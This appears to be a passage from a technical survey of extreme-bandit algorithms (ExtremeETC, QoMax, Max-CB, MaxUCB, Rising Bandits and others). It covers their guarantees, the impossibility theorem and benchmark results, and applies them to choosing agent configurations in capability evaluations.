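| Tail index α | 15 | 1.5 | 10 |
| C | 10⁸ | 1 | 10⁵ |
| Mean | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Expected best of 100,000 | 7.7 | 5,800 | 11 |

Arm 2 has the lowest mean and by far the highest expected maximum. ExtremeETC used about 7,000 pulls in its initial phase. Its regret then fell in proportion to n^{−0.333}, almost exactly the predicted n^{−1/3}. Achab and colleagues also report that the threshold approach can perform very well, though they gave Robust UCB a threshold and a moment bound computed from the true distributions.

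These arms are easy to tell apart because their expected maxima differ by a factor of more than 500, but ExtremeETC still has a loss when the experiment ends. It uses about 4,700 pulls on the two inferior arms. By the Fréchet formula, those pulls lower its expected maximum at the end by about 180, or 3% of the oracle's 5,800. The loss would fall below 1 only after nearly 600 billion pulls, even if the initial phase never grew.

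## What can be guaranteed without assuming a shape for the tails?

ExtremeHunter's guarantee depends on a guess about how quickly each arm's tail becomes Pareto, and no amount of data can confirm that guess. Nishihara and colleagues proved that without any assumptions about the tails, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than dividing the pulls equally among the arms. Later algorithms therefore keep one weak assumption, usually that a single arm beats all the others at sufficiently high scores.

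### The impossibility theorem

Regret in the theorem is the ratio n′/n from the first section, where n′ is the number of pulls the algorithm needs to match what the single-arm oracle achieves in n pulls. Rescaling or shifting the scores doesn't change this ratio, and it works equally well whether or not the scores have a ceiling. An algorithm has "no extreme regret" if, on every set of arms, the ratio's long-run upper limit is at most 1.

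Nishihara and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists. For any algorithm and any number of arms K, there are K distributions on which the ratio gets arbitrarily close to K, or exceeds it, at infinitely many horizons.

The factor of K arises in a simple game where one of K configurations succeeds with probability p on each run and the others never succeed. Every run returns 0 until the first success, so the algorithm learns nothing about which configuration is the good one until there is nothing left to gain. In whatever order it tries them, its first Kn − 1 runs include fewer than n runs of at least one configuration. If that is the good one, the algorithm is less likely to have succeeded than an oracle with n runs, so it needs at least Kn runs to match the oracle. This is enough to prove the theorem, because with only K configurations, at least one must fall short in this way at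 infinitely many horizons.

Nishihara and colleagues' own proof uses a richer example, in which the algorithm goes on finding better scores forever and still never learns which arm to play. They work with costs, but the example is easier to follow with scores between 0 and 1. Nearly every pull returns 0. The exceptions are an endless list of special scores, each much rarer than the last and much closer to 1. The i-th special score is 1 − a_i and turns up with probability a_i, where

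$$a_i = (8K)^{-(i!)^2}.$$

A roll of a fair K-sided die determines which arm can produce each special score. The oracle needs about log(1/a_i)/a_i pulls to be nearly certain of finding the i-th special score. With two arms, the list begins as follows.

| Special score | Chance per pull of the right arm | Oracle's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9375 | 1 in 16 | 45 |
| 0.999985 | 1 in 65,536 | 727,000 |
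| 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 in 2 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10⁴⁵ |

The best arm at each of these horizons is the one with the corresponding special score, so it keeps changing. Finding earlier special scores doesn't help the algorithm locate the next one, because a separate roll of the die placed each score. Averaged over the possible rolls, a pull of any arm finds the next special score with probability a_i/K, so the algorithm needs about K times as many pulls as the oracle to be equally sure of finding it. Even a small chance of missing the score dominates the average, because the previous special score is so much further from 1. The proof ends by showing that at least one fixed sequence of rolls puts the algorithm at this disadvantage at infinitely many horizons.

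These horizons are impractically long. With two arms, the lower bound in the proof first exceeds 1 at the seventh special score, where the horizon is a number with about 30 million digits. The simple game is more relevant to an evaluator because its factor of K appears at every horizon, including those short enough to be practical.

### What a factor of K means in practice

An evaluator who pulls K arms in turn needs at most K times as many pulls to do as well, on average, as one who pulls only the best arm, because after Kn pulls every arm has had n. With twenty configurations and 1,000 runs, this guarantees a result at least as good, on average, as 50 runs of the best configuration. No algorithm can guarantee more for every possible set of configurations.

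Streeter and Smith had given a similar example ten years earlier. One arm scores 1 with probability 0.001, the other scores 1 with probability 0.005, and both otherwise score 1/2. They called any attempt to maximise the best score here "hopeless", since the first informative result is a score of 1, which is already the maximum. An oracle that spends 500 pulls on the better arm succeeds 92% of the time, while splitting 500 pulls equally succeeds 78% of the time. An equal split needs about 834 pulls to match the oracle, which is less than twice the oracle's number because the worse arm sometimes succeeds too. Averaged over the two ways of labelling the arms, no other strategy does better than the equal split.

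For any distribution, the best of 59 independent samples is among the top 5% of possible results with a probability of at least 95%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Nishihara and colleagues call this the rule of 59. An evaluator who runs one configuration 59 times can therefore be fairly sure of seeing one of its top 5% of results. The rule doesn't establish how good those results are, or whether another configuration's would be better.

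Nishihara and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as proof that nothing can beat equal division in practice. They were interested in tuning machine-learning models, where they expected real problems to have helpful structure. For instance, many settings work well within a middle range and badly on either side of it. But they point out that an experimenter can't tell whether a cleverer method is beating random search without running random search as well, which offsets some of the efficiency gained.

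### Weak and strong vanishing regret

The guarantees for the algorithms in the rest of this section concern the gap in scores, or regret, not the ratio of pulls. Bhatt and colleagues say that regret vanishes in the weak sense if it becomes negligible relative to the oracle's expected maximum, and in the strong sense if it goes to zero. The difference is large with heavy tails, because the oracle's expected maximum grows without limit, so regret can vanish in the weak sense while still growing. Carpentier and Valko originally proved that ExtremeHunter's regret vanishes in the weak sense, and Achab and colleagues later proved that it vanishes in the strong sense for b of at least 1.

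When scores have a ceiling, both forms are almost worthless. In the first section's example, configuration A never scores above 0.6 and B scores 0.9 with probability 0.05. Suppose an algorithm runs B only on pulls 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and runs A otherwise. After a million pulls, it has run B seven times and has a 70% chance of never having scored 0.9. Its regret still vanishes, even in the strong sense, because it would run B infinitely often if it continued forever. But it would need about 10⁸³ pulls to match an oracle with 100 pulls.

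### One arm that dominates

Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, replace the model of the tail with a comparison between tails. Arm 1 dominates arm k if there are a score x₀ and a factor ρ greater than 1 such that

$$\Pr(X_1 > x) > \rho\,\Pr(X_k > x) \qquad \text{for all } x > x_0.$$

They assume that one arm dominates all the others, which they believe is the weakest condition anyone had used for extreme bandits. The tails can have any shape. In the previous section's example of two Pareto arms, arm B is x/8 times as likely as arm A to beat a score x. Arm B dominates because it is more than twice as likely to beat any score above 16. Two arms with the same tail index can also satisfy the condition if one has a larger C.

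Dominance excludes both examples behind the impossibility theorem. In the die-rolling example, every arm almost certainly has infinitely many of the special scores, so no arm stays ahead. The simple game has one best configuration, but its scores have a ceiling, above which every arm's probability is zero and the inequality fails. Baudry and colleagues restrict their analysis to scores without a ceiling.

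The condition helps because a dominating arm's advantage at high scores continues at even higher ones. An algorithm can therefore measure the advantage at scores that occur often and rely on it at scores that have hardly ever occurred. For Pareto arms, an algorithm that does this with a shrinking share of its budget can bring the ratio of pulls down to 1, which the theorem rules out in general. But nobody knows x₀, and two arms can look alike, or even appear in the wrong order, at every score that a feasible number of pulls would produce.

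### ThresholdAscent

Streeter and Smith published the first algorithm that assumes no particular distribution. ThresholdAscent counts how often each arm beats a threshold u and raises u as the scores improve. Before each pull, it takes these steps:

1. Raise u until fewer than s of the scores so far, from all arms together, exceed it.
2. For each arm k, compute the share p̂_k of its N_k pulls that scored above u.
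3. Add a margin for uncertainty and pull the arm with the highest total,

$$\hat p_k + \frac{w + \sqrt{2N_k \hat p_k w + w^2}}{N_k}, \qquad w = \ln\frac{2nK}{\delta}.$$

Here δ is a small error probability that the user chooses. Baudry and colleagues noticed that the algorithm needs to store only the s highest scores and the arms that produced them.

The number s sets the amount of exploration. With s = 1, the threshold always equals the best score so far, so no arm has a score above it and the algorithm plays the arms in turn. With a very large s, the threshold stays at its starting value of 0, and the algorithm looks for the arm that most often scores above 0. Streeter and Smith used s = 100.

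The margin makes the algorithm slow to stop pulling an arm. With five arms, 10,000 pulls and δ = 0.01, w is about 16. If the leading arm has beaten the threshold in 50 of its 1,000 pulls, its total is 0.109. An arm that has never beaten the threshold has a total of 32/N_k, so the algorithm keeps returning to it until it has been pulled about 295 times.

Streeter and Smith expected ThresholdAscent to work when two informal conditions hold. The same arm should be the most likely to exceed any given score above some fairly low threshold, and its advantage should grow as that score rises. The second condition is stricter than dominance, which allows the advantage to stay constant. They proved a regret bound for the procedure ThresholdAscent uses to solve the ordinary bandit problem, but not for ThresholdAscent itself.

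Streeter and Smith's evidence is the test on 169 scheduling problems in which QD-BEACON did badly. ThresholdAscent's total regret was 188 units of schedule length, compared with 345 for taking the rules in turn, and it found the best known schedule for 72% of the problems, compared with 56%. Streeter and Smith had chosen difficult problems, leaving out every one for which the strongest rule found its best schedule in more than 1% of its runs.

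Taking the rules in turn also did slightly better than using the strongest single rule for every problem, which had a regret of 355. This cannot happen in an ordinary bandit problem. It happened here because different rules were best for different problems, and a fifth of 10,000 pulls was often enough for the right rule to find a very good schedule. An evaluator with many tasks is in a similar position if no single scaffold is best for all of them.

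### Max-Median

Comparing two arms' tails by their highest scores favours the arm with more pulls. Max-Median, an algorithm from Bhatt and colleagues, corrects for this. If arm k has had N_k pulls and the least-pulled arm has had m, the algorithm takes arm k's score at rank N_k/m, rounded down, counting from the highest. For three arms with 10, 40 and 400 pulls, it compares the highest score of the first, the fourth highest of the second and the fortieth highest of the third. Each of these estimates the level that the arm beats about once in ten pulls. The algorithm then pulls the arm with the highest of these scores, except that with a small probability, which shrinks over time, it pulls an arm at random.

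Like Baudry and colleagues, Bhatt and colleagues assume that one arm dominates in the long run, but their guarantees also assume a general form for the tails. Regret vanishes in the strong sense if the tails shrink exponentially and in the weak sense if they shrink like a power of x. Unlike ExtremeHunter, Max-Median doesn't require the user to know anything about how quickly the tails take that form.

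Baudry and colleagues found a possible mistake in the 2021 version of Bhatt and colleagues' proof. The proof has to show that an inferior arm's ranked score is misleadingly high only a finite number of times, which requires the probabilities of this to have a finite sum. Baudry and colleagues recalculated the key bound and found that the probabilities didn't shrink fast enough for that, and they couldn't see how to repair the argument. Bhatt and colleagues published a journal version in 2023, which the objection doesn't address.

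The random pulls are also a practical weakness. Bhatt and colleagues suggest a probability of 1/(1+t) at step t, which gives only about ten random pulls in a run of 50,000. With twenty arms, at least one will probably never get a second pull. If that happens, m stays at 1, so rank N_k/m is the bottom of each arm's list, and the algorithm selects the arm whose lowest score is highest.

### Why compare quantiles of maxima?

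Even with equal numbers of pulls, comparing maxima is unreliable, because one unusually high score can decide the result. For two exact Pareto arms with C = 1 and tail indices of 1.5 and 2, the arm with the lighter tail has the higher maximum about 19% of the time after 100 pulls of each, and about 5% of the time after 10,000 pulls of each. Baudry and colleagues prove that the probability of picking the wrong arm can't shrink faster than a power of the number of pulls, with an exponent that depends on the ratio of the tail indices.

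Their alternative is the quantile of maxima, or QoMax. They divide an arm's scores into equal batches, find the maximum of each batch and take a quantile of those maxima, usually the median. A single freak score can affect only one of the maxima. If the 10,000 pulls of each Pareto arm form 100 batches of 100, the chance that the lighter-tailed arm ranks higher falls from 5% to less than 0.002%.

Once the batches are large enough, the chance of an error shrinks exponentially with the number of batches. This holds for any quantile and requires only that one arm dominates. The batch size needed depends on the arms. Baudry and colleagues calculate that three pulls per batch are enough for tail indices of 1.5 and 2. QoMax doesn't estimate an arm's expected maximum, so it can rank two arms but can't show how much better one is.

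### Two algorithms built on QoMax

QoMax-ETC pulls every arm equally often, computes each arm's QoMax and gives all remaining pulls to the arm with the highest value. Its regret has two parts: the loss from having fewer pulls left for the best arm, and the chance of choosing the wrong arm multiplied by the oracle's expected maximum. Baudry and colleagues recommend (log n)² batches of log n pulls. With that many batches, the chance of a wrong choice shrinks faster than any power of n, so the second part goes to zero. The first part does too if losing a tiny fraction of the pulls barely changes the best arm's expected maximum. They show that this holds for exponential tails and for power-law tails with an index above 1. Under these conditions, regret vanishes in the strong sense, whatever the other arms' tails look like.

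At a horizon of 50,000 pulls, the recommended exploration takes about 1,270 pulls per arm. At a horizon of 1,000 it takes 330, so exploring three arms uses almost the whole budget and exploring twenty is impossible. *Put CASH on Bandits*, which includes QoMax-ETC among its baselines for automated machine learning, cut the exploration to four batches of three pulls per arm, a fixed setting that the guarantee does not cover.

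QoMax-SDA doesn't need the horizon in advance. It works in rounds, and the arm it has selected most often so far is the leader. In each round, it compares every other arm's QoMax with the leader's QoMax, which it computes on a sample of the same size, taken mostly from the leader's recent scores. It then selects every arm that beat the leader or has been selected too few times. If there are none, it selects the leader.

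Selecting an arm adds one score to each of its batches, and the number of batches also grows. With the recommended settings, a challenger selected 100 times has about 21 batches of 100 scores each, for a total of more than 2,000 pulls.

For QoMax-SDA, Baudry and colleagues prove strong vanishing regret for exponential tails and weak vanishing regret for power-law tails. Under dominance alone, they prove only that the algorithm rarely selects inferior arms on average. To get from there to vanishing regret, they would need to show that the occasional runs with many pulls of inferior arms don't coincide with the runs in which the best arm would have produced its largest scores. They think this is true but could not prove it.

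### How the algorithms compare in simulations

Baudry and colleagues ran these algorithms on eight sets of simulated arms, with 10,000 simulations of 50,000 pulls for each set. The table gives the average percentage of pulls that went to the dominating arm. The QoMax columns use the median.

| Arms | QoMax-SDA | QoMax-ETC | Max-Median | ThresholdAscent | ExtremeHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Pareto | 92 | 89 | 72 | 53 | 79 |
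| 7 Pareto, two nearly tied | 58 | 60 | 86 | 31 | 46 |
| 10 exponential | 81 | 73 | 59 | 27 | 15 |
| 20 normal | 76 | 48 | 0 | 18 | 14 |
| 3 Pareto | 97 | 95 | 95 | 74 | 95 |
| 2 Pareto, 1 usually zero | 14 | 3 | 1 | 43 | 87 |
| 5 log-normal | 94 | 90 | 7 | 57 | 63 |
| 8 generalised normal | 91 | 82 | 31 | 44 | 82 |

QoMax-SDA did best on six of the eight sets. It even beat ExtremeHunter on the five Pareto arms, which fit ExtremeHunter's assumptions exactly. ExtremeHunter ran here with a much shorter initial phase than its theory requires, because the full phase would not fit into 50,000 pulls.

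Max-Median tended to give the best arm either nearly all its pulls or almost none. On the five Pareto arms, at least a quarter of its runs pulled the best arm fewer than 35 times. On the twenty normal arms, which all had the same mean, it settled on the one with the smallest spread, as an algorithm that compares worst scores would. Bhatt and colleagues had reported good results on these same arms, and Baudry and colleagues could not find out why their own results differed. On other sets of arms, the results differed partly because Baudry and colleagues ran longer simulations. Max-Median was often competitive up to about 10,000 pulls but improved little after that.

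An algorithm can give the best arm a low share of its pulls and still get a good best score. In the set with two nearly tied arms, QoMax-SDA divided about 90% of its pulls between those two. Its median best score was 3,000, compared with 3,100 for Max-Median, which pulled the better arm far more often.

Average best scores are even less reliable. On the three Pareto arms, ExtremeETC's average best score was 343,000 and ExtremeHunter's was 91,000, although their medians were almost the same (24,500 and 24,100). A few very large scores among 10,000 simulations produced the difference. Baudry and colleagues therefore estimated regret from a quantile of the best scores, using the quantile at which the oracle's best score equals its expected maximum.

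QoMax failed on Carpentier and Valko's second synthetic test, in which the arm with the heaviest tail usually returns 0. This arm dominates the Pareto arm with index 1.5 only at scores above about 56. At 50,000 pulls, QoMax-ETC's batches contain about eleven pulls each. In batches of that size, the median best score is 2.9 for the dominating arm and 6.4 for the Pareto arm, so adding more batches makes QoMax-ETC more likely to choose the wrong arm. The order reverses at about 290 pulls per batch. The recommended batch size is log n for a horizon of n pulls, so QoMax-ETC would need a horizon of about 10¹²⁶ pulls to use batches that large.

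Using a higher quantile helps because it gives more weight to the batches where rare scores appear. With the 90th percentile, batches of about 44 pulls are enough, and QoMax-SDA's share of pulls on the best arm rose from 14% to 36%. Also requiring at least 100 pulls per batch raised it to 60%. But to choose these settings, a user would have to suspect in advance that the best arm usually scores zero. ThresholdAscent, which has no guarantee, reached 43% with its usual settings.

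## What changes when scores have a ceiling?

Most evaluation scores have a ceiling, so no configuration has a heavy upper tail. Each configuration has a maximum score, and its expected best over n runs depends on how high that maximum is and how often a run comes close to it. In the first section's example, configuration A has a maximum of 0.6 and comes within 0.01 of it in one run out of ten. Configuration B has a maximum of 0.9 and reaches it in one run out of twenty.

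### Stopping once the best score is close enough

David and Shimkin (2016), in *PAC Lower Bounds and Efficient Algorithms for The Max K-Armed Bandit Problem*, asked how many pulls an algorithm needs to find a score close to the highest that any arm can produce. The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ, and the algorithm determines when to stop, with no fixed horizon. Its best score must be within ε of the highest possible score with probability at least 1 − δ.

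No algorithm can promise this without an assumption about the arms, because any arm might produce a much higher score once in a billion pulls. David and Shimkin assume that the user knows a function G that limits how rare the top scores can be. If M_k is the highest score that arm k can produce, then

$$\Pr(X_k > M_k - d) \ge G(d) \qquad \text{for every arm } k \text{ and every distance } d \le d_0.$$

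The user needs to know how often an arm comes close to its maximum, but not the maximum itself. Configuration A comes within d of its maximum with probability 10d, and configuration B does so with probability 0.05, so G(d) = d is a valid choice for both up to d₀ = 0.05.

On a pass-or-fail task, every configuration that can succeed has a maximum score of 1, so G is a lower limit on its success rate. Setting G to 0.05 means assuming, for example, that no configuration succeeds in only 1% of its runs.

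### How Max-CB works

David and Shimkin's algorithm, Max-CB (for "maximal confidence bound"), gives each arm an index that is very likely to be at least as high as the arm's true maximum:

$$\text{index}_k = \text{best score so far} + G^{-1}\!\left(\frac{W}{N_k}\right), \qquad W = 6\ln\!\left(K + \frac{K\ln(1/\delta)}{G(\varepsilon)}\right) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

N_k is the number of times Max-CB has pulled arm k, and G⁻¹(y) is the distance d at which G(d) equals y. Max-CB first pulls every arm slightly more than W/G(d₀) times. It then keeps pulling whichever arm has the highest index until that arm's margin, the second term of the index, is smaller than ε.

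The margin is the distance that each pull beats with probability at least W/N_k, so the probability that all N_k pulls fail to beat it is at most (1 − W/N_k)^{N_k}, which is less than e^{−W}.

Suppose an evaluator has twenty configurations, sets both ε and δ to 0.05, and assumes G(d) = d up to d₀ = 0.3. Then W is 45.6. A configuration with a best score of 0.60 after 200 runs has an index of 0.83, and one with a best score of 0.75 after 500 runs has an index of 0.84, so Max-CB would run the second one next. A configuration whose maximum is 0.3 below the best configuration's maximum drops out after about 152 runs. The margin falls below 0.05 only after 913 runs of a configuration.

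When G is proportional to d, halving the margin takes twice as many pulls, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. A maximum is therefore easier to estimate than a mean if scores near the maximum are common enough.

### How many pulls are necessary?

Let D_k be the distance between arm k's maximum and the highest maximum, but no less than ε and no more than d₀. David and Shimkin prove that the expected number of pulls Max-CB needs is at most

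$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{W}{G(D_k)} + K.$$

They also prove that every algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least

$$\sum_{k \ne k^*} \frac{1}{32\,G(D_k)}\,\ln\frac{3}{20\,\delta}$$

pulls on average, where k* is a best arm. This lower bound requires δ to be below about 0.0075 and G to be concave, which allows G(d) = d but not G(d) = d².

The proof of the lower bound takes an inferior arm and moves a little of its probability to scores just above the best arm's maximum, without violating the assumption about G. An algorithm that has rarely pulled this arm can't distinguish the original from the altered version, so it would miss the better scores if they existed. Ruling out such scores takes the most pulls for arms whose known scores are close to the best. A search with many nearly equal arms therefore takes many pulls, even though any of those arms would give a good result.

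David and Shimkin compare Max-CB with an algorithm that pulls a random arm every time. They take 10,000 arms with maxima of either 0.9 or 0.1, and set G(d) = 0.01d, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001. They calculate the comparison from their formulas, not from simulations.

| | One arm reaches 0.9 | 9,999 arms reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Max-CB | 3.52 × 10⁸ pulls | 1.56 × 10¹² pulls |
| Random arm each time | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ pulls | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ pulls |

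With 10,000 arms, Max-CB needs about 1/200 as many pulls as random choice if only one arm is good, but 23 times as many if 9,999 are good. Random choice takes K ln(1/δ)/G(ε) pulls in total, or 6.9 million per arm, and dividing the pulls equally would take the same number. Max-CB uses only about 20,000 pulls on each bad arm but 157 million on each good one. By these formulas, it needs fewer pulls than random choice as long as fewer than about 440 arms are good.

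Almost all the pulls in the right-hand column go towards checking that no arm is better than the others. With 9,999 good arms, about 6.9 million random pulls would get within 0.0001 of 0.9 with 99.9% probability, but an algorithm that doesn't know how many arms are good can't stop there. David and Shimkin leave open how to build one algorithm that does well in both cases.

Max-CB loses its advantage at the scale evaluators work at. In the example with twenty configurations, if one is best and the other nineteen fall short by 0.3, Max-CB needs about 3,800 runs. Under the same assumption about G, each run of the best configuration has at least a 5% chance of landing within 0.05 of its maximum. By the rule of 59, running every configuration 59 times therefore meets the same guarantee with 1,180 runs. At $10 a run, that costs about $12,000 instead of $38,000. Max-CB gives the best configuration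 15 times as many runs as the equal split does, and nineteen worse configurations are too few to make up the difference.

### What if G is wrong?

The more serious mistake is to choose G too high, which means assuming that the top scores are more common than they are. If the true probability is only qG(d), for some q below 1, David and Shimkin prove that Max-CB still comes within a larger tolerance ε′ of the best possible score with probability at least 1 − δ^q, where

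$$\varepsilon' = G^{-1}\!\left((KW)^{1-q}\,G(\varepsilon)^{q}\right).$$

For the twenty configurations, a G that is slightly too high (q = 0.9) raises the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.13 and the error probability from 5% to 6.7%. If G is twice as high as it should be, the formula gives a tolerance of 6.8, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1.

However, the formula is far too pessimistic in this example. The probability that the best configuration's index ever drops below its true maximum is at most 913e^{−qW}, which is still about 1% if G is four times too high. The extra runs that Max-CB needs therefore also protect it against a moderately wrong G. The equal split, with 59 runs per configuration, has less protection. If G is four times too high, its chance of getting within 0.05 of the best possible score could be as low as 52%.

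Neither method protects against a much larger error. Suppose one configuration scores 0.9 once in a thousand runs and 0.2 otherwise, and every other configuration has a maximum of 0.6. Max-CB runs the first configuration 153 times in the initial phase, with a 14% chance of seeing a 0.9. If it doesn't see one, that configuration's index is about 0.5, and Max-CB never runs it again. The evaluator would not be able to detect the mistake from the scores.

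If G is too low, the error probability is smaller than the user asked for, but Max-CB uses more runs than it needs. Halving G roughly doubles the number of runs.

### MaxUCB

Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger introduced MaxUCB in *Put CASH on Bandits*. MaxUCB has no stopping rule and doesn't require the user to supply G. They designed it for automated machine learning, where each arm is a type of model, such as a neural network or a set of decision trees. Each pull trains the model with one choice of hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, and returns its score.

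MaxUCB pulls each arm once. At every later step t, it pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\text{best score so far} + \left(\frac{c \log t}{N_k}\right)^2.$$

The weight c controls exploration, and Rezaei Balef and colleagues recommend 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. The added bonus shrinks very quickly as an arm gets more pulls. At step 100, it is 1.33 for an arm with two pulls, 0.21 for one with five and 0.01 for one with twenty. An arm whose best score is 0.3 below the leader's will have had only about five pulls by that step.

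Giving up on an arm this quickly is reasonable only if a few pulls are enough to show roughly what it can do. Rezaei Balef and colleagues express this with two constants for each arm, L and U, such that

$$L\,d \;\le\; \Pr(X_k \ge M_k - d) \;\le\; U\,d$$

for every distance d within the arm's range of scores. L plays the same role as G in Max-CB, since G(d) = Ld is a valid lower limit. If L is 1, at least one pull in ten lands within 0.1 of the arm's maximum, so 29 pulls are enough to get that close with 95% probability. Configuration A has L = U = 10.

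Their main theorem limits the expected number of pulls that MaxUCB wastes on an inferior arm i over n pulls:

$$\mathbb{E}[N_i] \;\le\; \frac{n^{\,1-2Lc\sqrt{\Delta_i}}}{1-2Lc\sqrt{\Delta_i}} + 2c\sqrt{U_i\,n}\,\log n.$$

Here L belongs to the best arm, U_i to the inferior arm, and Δ_i is the difference between their expected maxima over n pulls. The theorem is most useful when the best arm often scores near its maximum, the inferior arm rarely does, and the gap is large. If the user knows L and the smallest gap, they can choose c so that the regret shrinks in proportion to K log n/√n.

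This bound barely limits wasted pulls in short searches. With L = 2, U = 5, c = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, it allows 187 wasted pulls out of 200 on a single inferior arm. For a million pulls, it allows about 3% to be wasted. In experiments by Rezaei Balef and colleagues, the number of wasted pulls was much lower than the bound.

### Does the impossibility theorem still apply?

Rezaei Balef and colleagues argue that Nishihara and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply to automated machine learning, because its proof uses distributions with unrealistically small values of L. They are right if L is large, since it then takes few pulls to learn how good an arm is. But L equals p for a configuration that succeeds with probability p and otherwise scores 0. Assuming a large L therefore excludes the cases where success is rare, which are the ones that produce the theorem's factor of K.

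They support the assumption with data from four collections of machine-learning tasks. For each type of model on each dataset, they examined at least 200 pulls, repeated about thirty times. The scores had a ceiling and were left-skewed, meaning most hyperparameter choices scored close to the model's best and a minority did much worse. L was usually above 1 and U below 10. The distributions also changed little during most searches, so the ranking of the best arms stayed the same.

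Rezaei Balef and colleagues calculated L and U only between the 1st and 99th percentiles, which makes the estimates more stable. But a score that appears in one run out of 500 would have little effect on them, and an evaluator may be looking for that kind of score.

### Results on four benchmarks

Among the benchmarks, YaHPOGym has 6 types of model and 103 datasets, TabRepo has 7 types and 200 datasets, TabRepoRaw has the same 7 types and 30 datasets, and Reshuffling has 4 types and 10 datasets. Every algorithm had 200 pulls per dataset, or 250 on Reshuffling.

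On three of them, Rezaei Balef and colleagues also compared the bandits with a combined search, which treats the type of model as one more hyperparameter. This was a random search for TabRepo and SMAC, a program that uses earlier results to choose which hyperparameters to try next, for the other two. The table shows the number of datasets on which each bandit algorithm found a better model than the combined search.

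| Algorithm | TabRepo (of 200) | TabRepoRaw (of 30) | YaHPOGym (of 103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxUCB | 186 | 24 | 64 |
| Quantile Bayes UCB | 179 | 23 | 65 |
| Rising Bandits | 185 | 16 | 68 |
| QoMax-SDA | 172 | 9 | 59 |
| Ordinary UCB | 135 | 9 | 62 |
| Max-Median | 126 | 6 | 52 |

MaxUCB had the best average rank among the bandits. Quantile Bayes UCB, which looks for the arm with the highest 95th percentile, had nearly as many wins. QoMax-SDA and ordinary UCB had the worst average ranks, and both lost to SMAC on 21 of the 30 TabRepoRaw datasets. UCB looks for the arm with the highest average, and QoMax-SDA probably had too few pulls to fill its batches.

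MaxUCB's results depend on c. With c = 0, it always pulls the arm with the best score so far, and it beat SMAC on only 6 of the TabRepoRaw datasets instead of 24. On YaHPOGym, c = 0.8 would have won on 75 datasets instead of 64. Rezaei Balef and colleagues chose 0.5 because it worked well across these same benchmarks, so the comparison may make MaxUCB look slightly better than it is. MaxUCB also did worse in their tests on simulated arms that didn't fit its assumptions, such as Pareto arms.

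### Arms that improve with more pulls

In automated machine learning, later pulls of an arm can be better than earlier ones, because the search program learns which hyperparameters to try. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits*, built an algorithm around this. Rising Bandits tracks each arm's best score so far and assumes that it rises with diminishing returns. An arm's recent rate of improvement then limits how far it can still go:

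$$\text{highest possible final score} = \text{best score so far} + \text{recent gain per pull} \times \text{pulls left}.$$

The algorithm permanently drops an arm when this limit is no higher than another arm's best score so far. For example, an arm at 0.60 that has gained 0.001 per pull can reach at most 0.70 with 100 pulls left, so the algorithm drops it if another arm has already scored 0.72. Because real improvement is uneven, Li and colleagues suggest averaging the gain over the last seven pulls.

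They tested the method with 16 types of model on 30 datasets, with 500 pulls per dataset. It had the best score on 26 datasets when measured on the data used for the search, and on 20 when measured on fresh data. On one dataset, it dropped 13 of the 16 types within the first fifth of the pulls and used almost half of all the pulls on the best type. They also prove that the method does at least as well as splitting the pulls equally if n/K pulls per arm are enough to rule out every inferior arm.

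Assuming diminishing returns works badly when runs are independent and successes are rare, because the best score stays flat and then jumps. If configuration B scores 0.2 in each of its first eight runs, its average gain over the last seven is zero. The algorithm therefore sets B's upper bound at 0.2 and drops it in favour of A. This happens 66% of the time, no matter how many runs are left.

When arms improve, an algorithm that assumes fixed distributions can settle on the wrong arm. In *Put CASH on Bandits*, Rising Bandits had a lower average loss than MaxUCB on YaHPOGym, which includes datasets where the best arm changed during the search. One remedy is to pull every arm five to eight times before MaxUCB starts counting scores. This improved the final result on the few datasets with large changes but made early results worse on all of them.

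Rising Bandits lost its advantage over MaxUCB in a later comparison. Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger (2025), in *In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines*, tested both algorithms on 100 YaHPOGym datasets. Rising Bandits had a higher average loss at the end, 0.139 against 0.120 for MaxUCB, and also did worse after one third and two thirds of the budget.

Their own algorithm, PS-PFN, uses a neural network to try to predict each arm's future maximum from its scores so far. They trained the network on artificial sequences of scores, some flat and some rising. At each step, PS-PFN draws a random value from the prediction for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest value. It was ahead of MaxUCB on 26 of the 30 TabRepoRaw datasets after a third of the budget, but on only 11 by the end.

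A variant of PS-PFN accounts for some arms using more of the budget per pull. It estimates how many more pulls of each arm the remaining budget allows, and predicts the arm's maximum after that many. An evaluator could use the same calculation to compare a configuration that uses 50 million tokens per run with one that uses 2 million. In the tests, the variant allowed 3% to 17% more pulls but did not consistently improve the results, because the arms that used less of the budget were sometimes worse.

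Much of the other research on rising arms has a different goal. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) defines the best arm as the one with the highest average reward over the whole horizon, so a slow start counts against an arm. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) also concerns cumulative reward, but compares its conditions with those of earlier work on finding the highest single reward. In both cases, an algorithm can identify the best arm if the arms level off quickly enough. A scaffold that an evaluator keeps repairing between runs is a rising arm, and one that starts working only after many repairs would be the hardest to recognise.

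### Which of these conditions do evaluation scores meet?

Evaluation scores have a ceiling, as MaxUCB requires, and evaluators also have small budgets. The benchmarks used 200 pulls across six or seven arms, an average of about thirty per arm, which is realistic for a capability test. Scores from fresh runs of an unchanged configuration are even closer to a fixed distribution than scores from a hyperparameter search.

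MaxUCB's theorem assumes that scores vary continuously, so it doesn't cover pass-or-fail scores. On a single pass-or-fail task, the algorithm is harmless but doesn't help. Until the first success, every configuration has a best score of 0, so the index depends only on the number of runs, and MaxUCB tries the configurations in turn. The gap Δ also shrinks to zero as the number of runs grows, because every configuration that can succeed has the same maximum of 1.

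Graded scores are a better fit if most runs get close to the configuration's best. MaxUCB could easily judge an agent that usually completes nine or ten steps of an attack and never more. But a run that fails early may give no indication of how far the agent could have got. Hyperparameter searches rarely have this problem, because most choices that work at all give similar results.

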